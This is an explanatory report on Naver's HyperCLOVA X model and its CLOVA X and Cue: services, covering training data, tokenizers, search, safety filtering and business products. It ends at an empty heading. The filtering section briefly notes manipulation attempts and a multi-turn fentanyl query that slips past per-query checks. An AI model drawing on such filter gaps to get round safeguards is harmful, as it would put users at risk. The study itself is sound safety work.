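# Naver's 2023 launch of HyperCLOVA X, CLOVA X and Cue:

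## What Naver launched in August 2023

HyperCLOVA X is a large language model that the South Korean internet company Naver built mainly for Korean. Naver presented it in Seoul on 24 August 2023 with two public products that ran on it. CLOVA X was a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and Cue: (the colon is part of the name) was a search service that wrote answers to questions and showed its sources. Naver closed both products in April 2026 and moved their technology into newer features of its search engine, according to The Korea Times' *Naver winds down services to bolster AI, commerce businesses* (2026).

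A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It processes and generates text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's predictions. The model can then draft a letter, translate or answer a question by continuing the text a user typed. It can also produce a fluent but false answer, called a hallucination.

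Four of Naver's names are easy to mix up. CLOVA alone is the brand that Naver puts on many of its AI products.

| Name | What it is | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver's first large language model | May 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA X | The successor model, which is not itself a product for the public | Preview in February 2023, launch on 24 August 2023 |
| CLOVA X | A chatbot that ran on HyperCLOVA X | Beta from 24 August 2023 |
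| Cue: | A search service that ran on HyperCLOVA X | Closed beta from 20 September 2023 |

English-language reports also spell Cue: as "CUE:" or "Q:".

### Naver and its 2021 model

Naver started as a search engine in 1999 and was still Korea's largest in 2023, but by then search brought in less than half of its revenue. Naver's *Integrated Report 2022* (2023) gives the company's 2022 revenue as 8.22 trillion won. The search platform supplied 43.4% of that, shopping 21.9%, content such as online comics 15.4%, payments and other financial services 14.4%, and cloud computing 4.9%. About 550,000 sellers had shops on its Smart Store platform, and more than 30 million people had joined its payment service, Naver Pay. Naver also runs maps, a booking service, blogs, community forums called Cafe, and a question-and-answer site, Knowledge iN. A subsidiary, Naver Cloud, develops the language models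 and sells them to businesses.

Naver also uses those blogs and forums as training material. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how Naver's researchers assembled 561.8 billion tokens of mostly Korean text for HyperCLOVA. Blogs supplied 273.6 billion, nearly half. Cafe forums added 83.3 billion, news 73.8 billion, reader comments 41.1 billion and Knowledge iN 27.3 billion. The text came from Naver's own services, from partners and from outside sources.

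Published figures for the size of HyperCLOVA vary. When it announced the model on 25 May 2021, Naver (2021) gave 204 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, its chosen benchmark. Naver's figure is preferable to the 205 billion that sometimes appears. Kim and colleagues tested eight smaller models, the largest with 82 billion parameters, so their results are little guide to how the 204-billion model performed. KED Global's *Naver eyes global market with new LLM HyperCLOVA X* (2023) also gave 204 billion as the size of the new model. Naver's English launch release gives no parameter count, so the newspaper's figure appears to be carried over from 2021.

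Naver also said in 2021 that HyperCLOVA had learned from 6,500 times more Korean data than GPT-3. Kim and colleagues noted that Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text by character count, so a very large multiple was easy to reach. By February 2023 Naver was using the same figure to compare HyperCLOVA X with ChatGPT, and in August the press repeated it in a comparison with GPT-3.5. Because the ratio stayed the same when the models changed, it is best read as a fact about HyperCLOVA and GPT-3.

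The research did give Naver some reason to think that a model made for Korean could do better in Korean. The language attaches particles to nouns and endings to verb stems, and GPT-3's method of splitting text into tokens can break one Korean character into three pieces. Naver's researchers first separated stems, particles and endings, then turned the text into tokens. In small models of 1.3 billion parameters, using this method instead of GPT-3's raised the share of exact answers in a Korean reading test from 51.3% to 55.3%, and the score for sorting news headlines by topic from 48.3 to 58.7.

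The change slightly worsened translation from Korean into English. Even the 82-billion-parameter model scored only 10.4 on that task, compared with 40.3 for a dedicated translation system. The researchers suspected that their corpus contained too little English. Two years later, Naver advertised the new chatbot's English as well as its Korean.

Naver was using HyperCLOVA well before anyone could chat with it. From 6 May 2021, it corrected typing errors and suggested keywords in Naver's search. Staff with no programming skills could also use it to build prototypes in an internal tool, HyperCLOVA Studio.

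### From ChatGPT to August 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Search engines earn money by showing ads alongside their results, and people have less reason to look at those results if a chatbot answers their question. The threat became concrete soon afterward, when Microsoft built ChatGPT's technology into its own search engine, Bing.

It came at a poor moment for Naver. In *Naver Reports Operating Profit Decline Last Year*, Yuri Choi (2023) reported on 3 February that the company's operating profit had fallen 1.6% in 2022, its first drop in four years, as advertising slowed. When it announced these results, Naver also promised to release its answer to ChatGPT, a service with the working name SearchGPT, in the first half of 2023.

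On 27 February, at its developer conference DEVIEW, Naver previewed HyperCLOVA X and gave July as the launch date. Kim Yu-won, the chief executive of Naver Cloud, said customers would be able to combine the model with their own data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'... "Creating a Massive AI Ecosystem"* (2023). The search scientist Kim Young-bum showed what SearchGPT might do. In response to a request for a photogenic café in Seoul's Seongsu-dong district that stayed open until 10 p.m., it named and described one. At that stage the search project used a specialised model, OCEAN, which Naver had derived from the older HyperCLOVA and fitted to 20 years of search behaviour.

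Naver delayed both Cue: and HyperCLOVA X. On 21 June it chose the name Cue:, which was meant to suggest readiness to talk as well as "curation" and "curiosity". Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Launch AI Chatbot Service 'Q:' Next Month* still gave July as the launch date. On 29 June Ha Jung-woo, who headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, set HyperCLOVA X's launch for 24 August, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Unveil 'HyperCLOVA X' on August 24*.

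Naver published the full schedule on 21 July, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver Expands Large-Scale AI Ecosystem, Unveils Services Based on 'HyperCLOVA X'*. CLOVA X would launch in August, Cue: and a writing tool for selected bloggers in September, and the main business products in October. Naver had promised the search service by the end of June, so Cue: would be almost a quarter late.

### The DAN 23 conference

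Three days before the event, Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, wrote to shareholders that generative AI was the company's fourth turning point, after entering search, moving to mobile phones and entering online shopping. The letter, which Asia Business Daily's *Opening a New Growth Era with HyperCLOVA X* summarises, covers tools for sellers and companies as well as the consumer products.

Naver held its DAN 23 conference at the Grand InterContinental Seoul Parnas hotel for sellers, creators, investors and other partners. Naver (2023) listed twelve sessions in the programme, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. The morning sessions covered HyperCLOVA X, Cue:, shopping and advertising. The afternoon sessions covered business services, start-ups, AI ethics and robots, and then payments, online comics and second-hand fashion.

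In her 20-minute opening keynote, Choi argued that search and generative AI have the same purpose, to work out what people want and give it to them, and that Naver had been doing this for decades. She called the commercial side the "winning loop". Naver's English release that day described the loop as services and partners helping one another grow, which makes the platform grow. For example, if an AI tool helps the owner of a Smart Store shop write better listings, the shop sells more. Better shops bring more buyers to Naver, and more buyers attract more sellers and advertisers, who then want the tools too. HyperCLOVA X was supposed to speed this up.

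Online marketplaces often make this argument, and Choi gave no measurements to support it. Her argument implies that she expected the return to come from higher sales on the rest of the platform, so a chatbot could be useful to Naver without earning anything itself. She told reporters the same day that revenue would come first from business customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Most Korean AI of Naver... "Won't Be Outdone by ChatGPT"*.

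Some of the promised tools were more finished than others. CLOVA for Writing was the most concrete. It would suggest topics, draft text from keywords and improve the user's sentences inside Naver's blog editor. CLOVA for AD would put generative AI into advertisements across Naver's services. In the release, Naver promised sellers only unnamed technologies to make their work more efficient. Naver also showed products for companies, including a version of the model that could run inside a customer's own data centre.

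Naver also said it would open a second data centre, Gak Sejong, in the city of Sejong in November 2023 as the main site for its AI. It said the centre would have room for more than 600,000 server units and called it the largest in Asia belonging to a single company. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced plans with Naver and the investor Brookfield to expand an AI computing installation there from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028.

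Woochul Park of Naver and Hwaran Lee of Naver Cloud spoke in a 20-minute afternoon session titled "AI Ethics and Policies for everyone". Naver's release mentions ethics only in passing and announces no new rule or commitment. Korean audiences had reason to care about the subject after the recent controversy over Luda, a Korean start-up's chatbot, which involved users' sexual abuse of the chatbot, its handling of private data and its prejudiced replies. Kim and colleagues had discussed the case in their HyperCLOVA paper.

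Choi asked the government to let online platforms regulate themselves instead of imposing rules in advance. At the time, Korea's Fair Trade Commission wanted a platform law similar to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, KED Global reported.

### The investment figures

Choi told the conference that Naver had spent about 1 trillion won (roughly $754 million) on AI over the previous five years. Daum's *Naver's HyperClova X AI unrivaled in Hangeul* (2023), a Korea Herald story, gives a similar $756 million. The Korea Times' *Naver launches upgraded Korean-based hyperscale AI service HyperCLOVA X* gives "$754 billion", plainly a misprint. KED Global's "$3.8 billion" is also a mistake, since it implies about 263 won to the dollar, while the $754 million and $756 million figures imply more than 1,300.

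Naver got the second figure wrong in its own English release, which describes the company as "consistently investing 22% of its operating profit" in research and development. In 2022 Naver spent 1,809.1 billion won on research and development, more than its entire operating profit of 1,304.7 billion. That spending was 22.0% of revenue, and Naver (2022) also lists the 22.0% as a share of sales in the Korean edition of its annual report.

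Naver spent 20.6% of its sales on research in the first half of 2023, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *R&D spending at Naver, Kakao hits record high in H1*. One account of the keynote, Daum's *Naver unveils hyper-scale AI model HyperCLOVA X as new growth engine* (2023), gives "operating revenue" where the release gives operating profit. This is probably a translation error, since the Korean terms, *yeongeop suik* and *yeongeop iik*, differ by only one syllable.

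The correction makes Naver's research budget look much larger, but most of it was probably not for AI. A trillion won over five years averages 200 billion won a year, about a ninth of Naver's 2022 spending on research and development.

### What the public could use

CLOVA X opened as a free beta at 4 p.m. on the day of the conference. People could apply by searching for its name on Naver, opening the application page and entering an email address, according to Asia Business Daily's *Introduction to Business Strategy Based on 'HyperCLOVA X'*. Choi described the beta as a test with a limited number of users. Its Skills, links to other services meant to supply what the model lacked, would start with Naver's own shopping and travel services and later include outside companies.

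Naver only presented Cue: that day. The beta began at 10 a.m. on 20 September, on desktop computers only, and users had to apply with a Naver account and wait for approval. In the release for that date, Naver (2023) said the restrictions were meant to keep the service stable and that it would work on hallucinations during the test. It described CLOVA X as a tool for writing and other work, and Cue: as one for everyday searches that might end in a purchase or a booking. Naver planned to start building Cue: into its main search engine in November. Until then the audience for Cue: was bound to be small, since it did not work on phones and Naver's mobile front page had 35 million users a day in 2022.

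## Naver's case for a Korean rival to ChatGPT

Naver had to serve Korean users better than OpenAI did, though it didn't need a better model to do so, and it gave three reasons to think it could. It had more Korean text for training. It owned shopping, map and booking services that a chatbot could use to carry out tasks for users. It also ran a search engine that could supply current facts, which a model alone might get wrong or make up. Only the first advantage depends on the model itself, so a foreign company could build a better model than HyperCLOVA X and still lack Naver's services and search index.

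### More Korean text

A language model is most reliable on subjects that come up often in its training text. Small Korean towns, local law and regional dialects rarely come up in English, and a model trained on little text about them tends to invent plausible answers. In June 2023, Ha Jung-woo of Naver Cloud said that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard had recommended nonexistent places for trips to Buyeo and Gongju, two former royal capitals, Asia Business Daily reported. Naver addressed this problem with its own archive, training HyperCLOVA X on five decades of news and nine years of blog posts, according to KED Global's report at the launch. Korean publishers objected to this use of their articles.

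Naver's best-known evidence was its claim that HyperCLOVA X had been trained on 6,500 times more Korean text than ChatGPT, a figure it had earlier used to compare HyperCLOVA with GPT-3. In 2021 Naver said that 97% of HyperCLOVA's data, or about 545 billion tokens, was Korean. At that ratio, GPT-3's data would have included about 84 million Korean tokens, which is plausible.

Naver's product page has since made the same comparison with GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published what that model's training data contained. A description of HyperCLOVA X on Futurium, a European Commission website, leaves out the word "Korean" and so describes the training data as a whole as 6,500 times larger than GPT-3's. Kim and colleagues had aimed for a corpus comparable in size to GPT-3's, so the ratio makes sense only for the Korean part.

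Even the original ratio does not measure how well a model handles Korean. Asia Business Daily's *Naver AI Training Requires 'Korean Linguistics Knowledge'* pointed out that the size of a dataset is not an absolute guide to accuracy. Skills learned in one language can also transfer to another. Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) reports that training Naver's own model to follow instructions in Korean or English could make it follow them in the other language too. A rival with far more English text and computing power could therefore close part of the gap without collecting much more Korean text.

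Naver's choice of training data also complicates the argument. Korean fell from 97% of the data for HyperCLOVA to about a third for HyperCLOVA X. Another third was text in other languages, mostly English with some Japanese, German and French, and the rest was code. A third is still a lot of Korean by the standards of English-centred models, but Naver evidently thought that English and code would improve the product more than almost entirely Korean data would. The technical report gives shares but no total, so it is unclear whether HyperCLOVA X learned from more Korean text than its predecessor.

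After this first stage, Naver trained the model on instructions paired with good answers so that it would carry out requests, a step called instruction tuning. People then compared alternative answers, and Naver trained a second model to predict their preferences. Using this second model, Naver trained HyperCLOVA X to write answers that it scored highly.

On launch day Sung Nako, Naver Cloud's head of technology, said that HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-3.5 in 75% of comparisons, according to Daum. GPT-3.5 ran the free version of ChatGPT, so it was a fair comparison for a free Korean chatbot, but OpenAI had offered a better model, GPT-4, since March.

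### Fewer tokens for the same Korean

The evidence is stronger for Naver's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer builds its fixed vocabulary from sequences that occur often in sample text. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens while Korean words break into fragments. Naver's engineers gave HyperCLOVA X a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the same size as GPT-4's, but fitted it to Korean grammar, as they had done for HyperCLOVA.

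*HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* then compares four tokenizers on 1,000 documents in each language and 1,000 samples of code. The table gives the report's average number of tokens per document for each tokenizer. Gemma is a Google model and LLaMA is Meta's.

| Tokenizer | Korean | English | Japanese | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 676 | 1,358 | 1,009 | 2,804 |
| GPT-4 | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,262 | 2,384 |
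| Gemma | 1,019 | 1,354 | 717 | 2,915 |
| LLaMA | 2,079 | 1,552 | 1,404 | 3,265 |

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Naver trained HyperCLOVA X with a window of up to 32,768 tokens, enough for 48 of these average Korean documents. The same window would hold 23 with GPT-4's tokenizer. A user could therefore give the model about twice as much Korean to summarise. If both companies charged the same price per token, processing the same Korean text would also cost about half as much. For code, however, HyperCLOVA X needed 18% more tokens than GPT-4.

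On its product page, Naver uses this to claim that HyperCLOVA X can run up to twice as fast as English-centred models, and at lower cost. That follows only if the models take the same time to process each token, which a token count doesn't show. A compact tokenizer also doesn't make the model's answers correct.

Researchers outside Naver have measured the disadvantage for Korean in other models. *Korean Penalty of Large Language Models Derived by the Tokenizer* (2024) compares four tokenizers, including GPT-4's, on sentences translated between English and Korean. The disadvantage grew steadily as the Korean version became longer relative to the English one.

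OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024, a month after Naver's technical report, and its *Hello GPT-4o* lists examples of text in a range of languages that now takes fewer tokens. The two-to-one ratio therefore describes GPT-4 and should not be applied to its successors. Naver also kept working on the problem, and in January 2026 *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* still reported better compression of Korean than with tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer software.

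### From an answer to a purchase

A model's training data doesn't include information from after its training ends, such as today's price of a lamp or whether a hotel has a room tonight. Naver designed CLOVA X's Skills to get this information through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another.

The travel app Triple provides a good example. Naver (2024) describes a request for a four-day trip to Osaka, and Naver's *Skill and function calling* (2025) explains what happens behind such a request:

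1. The user turns on the Triple Skill and asks for an itinerary.
2. A planner model analyses the request and decides which Skill it needs.
3. The model selects an API, fills in the details that the API requires and sends the request.
4. Triple returns its data.
5. A final model turns the data into a readable itinerary, with links to Triple's app for reserving rooms and tours.

Naver Cloud's *CLOVA Studio Glossary* uses "Skill" for the whole sequence from choosing the API to writing the reply. In Naver's 2024 examples, the user switched on a particular Skill before asking a question, so there was little left for the planner to select.

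The Skill ended with a link, and the user still had to make the booking. In 2025, Naver distinguished Skills, which it described as a way to fetch outside data, from function calling, a separate feature it offered developers for tasks such as sending an email. With function calling, the model proposes an action and the developer's software carries it out.

Outside partners joined slowly. The car-sharing company Socar joined in November 2023, and the grocer Kurly, the job site Wanted and Triple followed with an update on 30 January 2024. When Naver listed the main Skill services again in April 2025, it named no new partners.

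Cue: came closer to completing a purchase because Naver owned more of the services involved. At the September launch, Naver gave the example of a user asking for a zucchini pancake recipe for the autumn holiday Chuseok and a place to buy the ingredients. Cue: would give the ingredients and method, then link to Naver's grocery service, where the user could order for quick delivery to a stored address. A reporter tried a similar request with leftover japchae, a noodle dish, for Asia Business Daily's *More Delicate than Bard but Not Smarter... Naver AI Search Q:*. Under the recipe, Cue: showed products from shops near the user's registered address, which could be ordered in a few clicks.

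Naver gave other examples that depended on data from its own platform. Cue: could look for table lamps under 200,000 won with same-day delivery, or find a pet-friendly café on Jeju Island and link to its booking page. Ordinary web text is a poor source for stock and delivery times, so a foreign chatbot would need agreements with Korean shops, or with Naver, to answer equally well.

This was probably Naver's strongest advantage, though the technique was not unique. The Asia Business Daily noted in the same trial that Google had just connected Bard to Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Naver's advantage was the Korean sellers on its marketplace. But Naver also had an interest in sending buyers to those sellers, and its marketplace might not stock the cheapest lamp in Korea for someone looking for one.

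### One question through Cue:

Cue: searched first and wrote its answer from the pages it found, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Most public information about how it works comes from Naver researchers. *Taxonomy and Analysis of Sensitive User Queries in Generative AI Search System* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a generative service that runs alongside Naver's search engine. The paper does not name Cue: in its text, but it links to the product's terms of service.

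At launch, Naver offered a sample question about plants that a beginner could keep in a studio apartment, and how to look after them. Combined with the researchers' description, it gives the following path:

1. A classifier checks whether the question is sensitive. This one should pass.
2. The system plans its searches. It looks for the features of plants that suit a studio, and then for care instructions.
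3. Naver's search engine retrieves web pages for each search.
4. An evidence selector picks out the pages that may contain an answer.
5. The system summarises those pages.
6. It checks the facts for consistency.
7. The user receives the answer with its sources, a link to the full search results and suggested follow-up questions.

Naver called the planning stage multi-step reasoning and showed users the steps. When asked about supplements for tired office workers, Cue: searched for suitable products, then dosages, then comparisons between the products. With a keyword search, the user would have had to run those searches one at a time and combine the results.

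Naver said all this took less than ten seconds (Jeong, 2023, *Naver’s 'Cue:' throws down the gauntlet to MS Bing Chat*). It also said that Microsoft's chatbot often got complex Korean questions wrong and that Cue: reasoned better in Korean. Jeong added that Cue: sometimes gave completely unrelated answers.

Search should reduce hallucination because it gives the model a relevant text and lets the user open the source. Naver put the reduction at 72%. KED Global applied the figure to Cue:, while Daum applied it to Naver's Korean model more generally. Neither gave a starting rate, so the drop could be from 50 false answers in 100 to 14, or from 10 to about 3.

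The plan may still miss the point of the question, or the selector may choose a poor page. A consistency check can catch a summary that departs from its sources, but not an error that the sources share. In one early press trial, Cue: gave an outdated answer even though its listed sources included newer information.

Three years later Naver was still trying to reduce false answers. Lee (2026), in *If You Don't Know, Just Ask*, reports that Naver had trained the model for its newer AI Tab search to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, whereas the earlier model had tended to give a plausible answer anyway. Naver said the change lowered hallucination rates by up to 30 percentage points, which suggests that search alone had left many false answers. By then the company had stopped trying to come first on every general benchmark and based its case on search, shopping and reservations.

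### The first 70 days of queries

Jo and colleagues analysed every query from the service's first 70 days. Counting from 20 September 2023, that period ended on 28 November, three days before Naver added Cue: to its main search engine (covered in Asia Business Daily's *From Restaurant Search to Reservation in One 'Q'... Naver AI Search Applied*). The data therefore comes from people who had applied for a desktop trial.

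Active users were young and mostly male, with 2.6 men for every woman. Of these users, 33.7% were in their twenties, 31.8% in their thirties, 21.8% in their forties, 9.6% in their fifties and 3.0% over 60.

Queries peaked in the first three days. Daily totals then ranged from 50% to 85% of the peak, with more use on weekdays than at weekends. Naver kept the numbers themselves confidential. The curve suggests that many users stayed after their initial curiosity, but it is weak evidence of demand because Naver decided how many people to let in.

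The researchers were mainly interested in sensitive queries, which made up 3–4% of the daily total. They sorted these into 12 categories in three groups.

| Group | Category | What it covers | Share of sensitive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Felony crimes | Planning or promoting serious crime | 9.9% |
| Legal | Age-restricted content | Sexual and other adult material | 4.9% |
| Legal | Privacy | Private details about a person | 1.9% |
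| Legal | Minor copyright infringement | Free access to paid films, for example | 4.3% |
| Ethical | Discrimination | Hostility to a group, or demeaning comparisons | 36.1% |
| Ethical | Suicide and self-harm | Intent, or requests for methods | 1.6% |
| Ethical | Profanity | Insults and requests for them | 2.4% |
| Ethical | Personification of the system | "Act like my girlfriend", for example | 12.2% |
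| Service | High-stakes domains | Medical and legal questions that need an expert | Under 0.1% |
| Service | Future prediction | Share prices or the outcome of an event | 7.9% |
| Service | Disputed facts | Questions on which beliefs or national views differ | 17.8% |
| Service | Error-inducing queries | Trick questions and attempts to manipulate the model | 1.1% |

Discrimination and disputed facts together account for more than half. Questions about drug crime rose when Korean celebrities came under suspicion, and the war between Israel and Hamas brought more queries about disputed facts and what would happen next. Crime and disputed facts took a larger share than usual in the first three days, and the researchers suspected that early users were deliberately testing the system.

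### Blocking too much or too little

To find these queries, Naver built a classifier by adding a final layer to HyperCLOVA X and training only that layer. The researchers kept 300 of the dataset's 6,761 examples for testing, and the classifier labeled 87% of those correctly. It wrongly flagged 18 of the 175 harmless queries, about one in ten.

That error rate cannot have held in daily use, because it would have produced about 100 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary queries, and the system flagged only 30 to 40 per 1,000 in total. Real queries were probably much easier than the test examples, and Naver's hand-written rules let through some that the classifier would have blocked.

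Naver's daily checks are more informative. Staff reviewed about 50 flagged queries a day, 3,692 in all, and judged 2,201 harmful and 745 definitely or apparently safe. They could not decide on the other 746. Jo and colleagues report that 74.7% of the flags were right, but this excludes the undecided queries. Including them, the figure would be between 59.6%, if all of them were harmless, and 79.8%, if all were harmful.

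Accuracy on the measure that gave 74.7% rose from 67.4% at the start of the trial to 75.2% in the latest check. If about a quarter of flags were wrong, the filter wrongly flagged just under 1% of all queries. Staff sampled only flagged queries, so the checks don't measure how often the filter missed queries it should have flagged.

Both mistakes matter to a search company. A filter that blocks too much keeps legitimate answers from users and can restrict speech. Questions about men and women are at obvious risk of being blocked, since those two words were among the most common in the discrimination category. But if Cue: answered an offensive question, readers could take the reply as Naver's own opinion. An ordinary list of links carries less of that risk because other people wrote the pages.

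Cue: was reliable partly because Naver chose to err on the side of blocking queries. Naver avoided writing answers to queries that it considered discriminatory or factually contentious, told users why it had blocked a query and let them report mistakes. Staff could also add a pattern to a list of permitted or forbidden queries without retraining the model.

The study assessed each query in isolation, although the service accepts follow-up questions, so it could miss harmful requests that develop over several questions. Its example is a user who asks why fentanyl is harmful, then whether it needs a prescription, and then how to get it without one.

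## Naver Cloud's offer to businesses

Unlike someone using CLOVA X for free, a bank or a ministry has reasons to pay for a Korean model. Its work depends on Korean statutes and procedures, and it holds records that it can't send to just any outside company. Naver Cloud's offer to businesses addressed both needs. Choi expected the first revenue to come from businesses. On launch day Sung Nako said that companies targeting the Korean market would "have no choice but to choose us", Asia Business Daily reported.

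### The sovereign AI argument

Naver Cloud called its idea sovereign AI. In its statement on Futurium, it defines this as infrastructure and a model that let each country or company fully own and control its data under its own policy. The case for buying HyperCLOVA X on these grounds has four premises:

1. Many tasks in a Korean office require knowledge of Korean law, finance and administration.
2. Models trained mostly on English do those tasks worse and cost more to run in Korean.
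3. Some companies and public bodies must keep their data under their own control.
4. A Korean provider can meet these needs better than a foreign one.

Naver Cloud illustrates poor knowledge with a Korean internet joke. Someone asked ChatGPT about the time Sejong, the 15th-century king, threw a MacBook, and ChatGPT made up a story about it. The example is weak evidence about ChatGPT's knowledge of Korean law or finance, because a model that can correctly identify Sejong may still produce a false answer when the question contains a false premise.

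Naver Cloud cites an experiment in which GPT-4 cost 347% more to use in Korean than in English. But a buyer needs to compare GPT-4 with HyperCLOVA X in Korean, and in Naver's own tokenizer test, GPT-4 used only about twice as many tokens as HyperCLOVA X for Korean text.

The need for control is real, but Naver Cloud defines it the same way for a country and a company. Korea gains some independence if a Korean company trains the model and runs the servers. But a bank that sends its records to Naver's data centre has still given them to another company. To avoid that, the bank would have to run a model on machines in its own building, where a downloadable foreign model would also work. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, at least for a private company.

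### Products and dates

In its schedule of 21 July 2023, Naver (2023) promised selected companies a preview of CLOVA Studio with HyperCLOVA X in August, and a full release in October. Customers use CLOVA Studio to adapt the model and connect it to their software. Naver also promised an October release of Neurocloud for HyperCLOVA X, which runs in a customer's own data centre.

Naver (2023) announced on 30 October that CLOVA Studio had offered HyperCLOVA X since 18 October and that Neurocloud was ready. NAVER Cloud's *CLOVA Studio release notes* give the CLOVA Studio date as 17 October. Unlike Cue:, both products were on time. A third, CLOVA Studio Exclusive, was due by the end of 2023 but came out on 25 January 2024.

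Naver added HyperCLOVA X to two existing products, CLOVA Studio and Neurocloud. CLOVA Studio had been in closed beta since February 2022. Neurocloud began in July 2020, when Naver's cloud business started installing dedicated hardware on customers' premises, as Buaeri reported in *Naver Launches 'Neuro Cloud'*.

The table compares the three plans, using the descriptions in NAVER Cloud's *CLOVA Studio*.

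| | CLOVA Studio Basic | CLOVA Studio Exclusive | Neurocloud for HyperCLOVA X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Naver Cloud's shared servers | Dedicated servers at Naver Cloud | The customer's data centre |
| Who manages the data centre and security policy | Naver Cloud | Naver Cloud | The customer |
| Tuning | Light only | Light and full | Light and full |
| Guaranteed capacity | No | Yes | Yes |
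| Price | Per token | Monthly, by tokens per minute | On request |

Light tuning here means parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Full tuning also trains the model on sample answers and on people's preferences, as Naver had done with HyperCLOVA X itself.

A company on the Basic plan would typically go through four steps:

1. Staff write instructions and a few examples in a test page called Playground, which requires no programming.
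2. If the answers aren't good enough, they upload the company's own examples and tune the model.
3. CLOVA Studio issues an API for the result.
4. The company's software sends text to the API and receives the model's reply, and Naver Cloud charges for the tokens.

Prices per token depend on the model. In April 2024 Naver introduced HCX-DASH, a faster model at one-fifth of the price of its main model, HCX-003. Naver states this price clearly in the main text of its release, although a subheading reads "by one-fifth", which would be a much smaller discount.

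Early customers could enter less text than the technical report might suggest. In CLOVA Studio, HCX-003 accepted at most 7,600 tokens of input, even after an expansion in January 2025. That is about 11 average Korean documents, while the window in the technical report would hold 48. Naver Cloud lifted this limit in April 2025 with HCX-005, which has a 128,000-token window.

### How a bank might choose

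Suppose a Korean bank wants a model to check 10,000 loan documents a month against its lending rules. If they are as long as the documents in Naver's tokenizer test, HyperCLOVA X would process 6.8 million input tokens and GPT-4 would process 14.2 million. For input, GPT-4 would be cheaper only if its price per token were less than 48% of Naver's. OpenAI's newer tokenizers narrow this gap. These costs may also be small compared with the cost of a bad loan, so the bank could reasonably pay more for whichever model makes fewer mistakes.

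The loan files also contain customers' incomes and debts. Korea's network separation rules have long required financial companies to isolate their internal systems from outside networks. This is an obstacle to using either OpenAI's API or CLOVA Studio Basic, since both run on servers outside the bank. Neurocloud avoids the problem because Naver Cloud installs the hardware and model inside the bank and connects them to the bank's internal network. However, the bank has to commit to dedicated machines and still relies on Naver Cloud to run them.

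The bank would have little reason to choose Neurocloud for advertising copy written from public information. It could try Basic and a foreign API on the same task and buy the better one. Control over data, Naver's strongest argument, is therefore mainly a reason to buy its most elaborate product.

That argument may also lose some of its legal support. In May 2026 Korea's Financial Services Commission set out plans to relax the separation rules and encourage the use of AI (*Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, 2026). If banks have more freedom to use outside services, they can also use foreign ones.

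### Contracts and memoranda

Naver named few paying customers at the start. The October 2023 release mentions start-ups and other companies that had used the model since July for teaching materials, career advice and customised documents, without naming them. Choi spoke of foreign partners she could not yet identify.

By August 2024 Naver had signed 65 memoranda of understanding involving HyperCLOVA X, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Even with HyperCLOVA X ecosystem built, investment lags behind*. A memorandum records an intention to work together and usually does not require a purchase. The partners included the education office of North Gyeongsang Province, which planned to use the model to help school staff find documents.

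Hyundai Department Store had gone further, using HyperCLOVA X as the main engine of its copywriting tool, Louis. The tool reportedly cut the time for a first draft from more than two weeks to under three hours on average. Much of those two weeks was presumably spent waiting, so the time saved reflects the store's process more than the model's quality.

The Bank of Korea is the clearest example of a signed contract. In 2025 it agreed to buy Neurocloud and have HyperCLOVA X trained on the bank's own data, with service to begin in October, according to Venture Square's *Naver Cloud to Provide Dedicated Generative AI Platform*. The bank and Naver launched the system, BOKI, on 21 January 2026, about three months late. The Korea Times' *BOK teams up with Naver* (2026) reports that development took 18 months and that the bank prepared more than 1.4 million documents for it. BOKI helps staff with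 research, internal rules, document summaries, data analysis and translation, all inside the bank's network.

The bank's governor, Rhee Chang-yong, said at the launch that most countries use services from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and concentrate on protecting their data, rather than developing their own models. BOKI shows that Naver can deliver a private system to a demanding customer, but other central banks with similar worries about secrecy have accepted foreign models.

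An executive said in September 2026 that Naver Cloud had also built a platform for the nuclear industry with Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (Jung, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 전장⋯민군 융합으로 함께 진화*).

### How many organisations used CLOVA Studio

Naver said in October 2023 that more than 1,000 companies and institutions were using CLOVA Studio. HyperCLOVA X had gone on sale there less than two weeks earlier, so most of them must have joined during the beta, which began with the older model. The total passed 1,500 in January 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expanding the HyperClovaX Ecosystem*, and 2,000 that April. It was still about 2,000 in August 2024.

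In April 2025, however, Naver Cloud's product page listed "over 1,000" current users. Both figures can be right, because in April 2024 Naver had counted everyone who had ever used the tool, and up to half may have stopped using it. Naver Cloud may also have left an old figure on the page.

Neither count distinguishes a company that tried ten prompts from one that runs its customer service on the model. Neither includes revenue, the number of tokens or how many customers renewed.

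Naver reports revenue for its enterprise division as a whole. It reached 193.3 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier, as Han (2026) reported in *韓 클라우드 3사, AI 열풍에 활짝*. Part of the growth came from a project in Saudi Arabia to build digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of real places, so the total is a poor measure of HyperCLOVA X sales.

### The pull of stronger foreign models

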